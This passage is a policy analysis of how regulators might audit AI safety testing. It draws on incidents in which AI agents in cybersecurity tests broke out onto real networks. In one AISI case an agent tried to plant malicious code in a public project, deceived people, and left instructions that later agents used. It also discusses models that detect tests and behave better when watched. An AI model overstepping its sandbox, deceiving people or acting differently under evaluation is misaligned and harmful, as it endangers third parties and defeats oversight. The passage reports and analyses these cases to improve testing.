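On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff realised that the search had missed a set, and they found a fourth incident in it. They then scanned some 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

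No outsider could have done this scan without Anthropic's records. Even with them, a person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. An official who wants to know whether there was a fifth incident should give Anthropic's scan more weight than a clean result from outsiders who prompted the released model for a month. The outsiders would be more independent, but they would be testing the model instead of searching the records for an incident.

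The scan still needs checking. Anthropic knew about the four incidents before the scan began, so finding them again is little evidence that it works. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The scan also used Claude to judge Claude's behavior. Having outsiders read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help. If they read 300 and found nothing, then by the rule of three, as many as 1% of the rest, or 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain an incident. It would be better to let METR hide a few dozen staged incidents among the real records and count how many the scan finds.

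The same reasoning applies to tests on partly trained models and to records of how staff use a model before its release. It does not apply to jailbreaks of a product on sale, which anyone with an account can look for. In the fourth incident, Anthropic's staff found the gap before METR had read anything, because they were preparing files for someone else to read. An official could create that incentive with almost no effort.

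### Models that suspect a test

Any tester hopes that a system will behave in the test as it does in use, but language models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In a UK government test, reported with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has likewise found that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

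Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in 10% of risky situations when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will see harm in only 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in 5% of risky situations in real use, it will do harm in 9.5% of them, more than twenty times as often.

The 96% figure alone doesn't prove that anything like this is happening. A model can consider whether it is being tested and reject the idea, and a model that does suspect a test may behave just as it would have anyway. A regulator would also need to know how often the same model considers this possibility during real work. If that figure is also 96%, suspicion can't explain much of a difference in behavior between tests and use. The vendor has the records to find out, so a regulator should ask for both figures.

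Testers could also report results separately for runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. In the invented case, about 40 of 1,000 runs would fit this description, and about four of those would involve harm, which gives the true rate of 10%. This works only if models write down their suspicions, which they may not do. Independent testing doesn't solve this problem either, because an outsider's artificial scenario may be as easy to recognise as the vendor's. Insiders can at least build scenarios from real work, and embedded evaluators could too if the company lets them.

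### When the test does the harm

AISI discovered a different problem on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its research systems. Its testers had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to improve its chances. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

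| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the tasks were also faulty, and led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the intended limits. But AISI also saw the behaviour in some runs where the task was sound, and nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The testers had set out to measure hacking skill and found a type of failure they hadn't expected, at a severity they hadn't expected, which is a good argument for letting outsiders search widely.

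On 23 October AISI published a follow-up in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or better at recognizing AISI's tests.

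Vendors' tests go wrong too. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Neither government involvement nor a private contract guaranteed a secure test environment, so a regulator that requires adversarial testing of powerful agents should set conditions for containing the agents, whoever runs the tests.

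After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. As a result, one of the few outside testers with deep access could not run some of its most important tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, and that it was resuming most of the work. The new controls may also make it easier for a model to recognise a test, because a real attacker's agent would not find most of the internet blocked.
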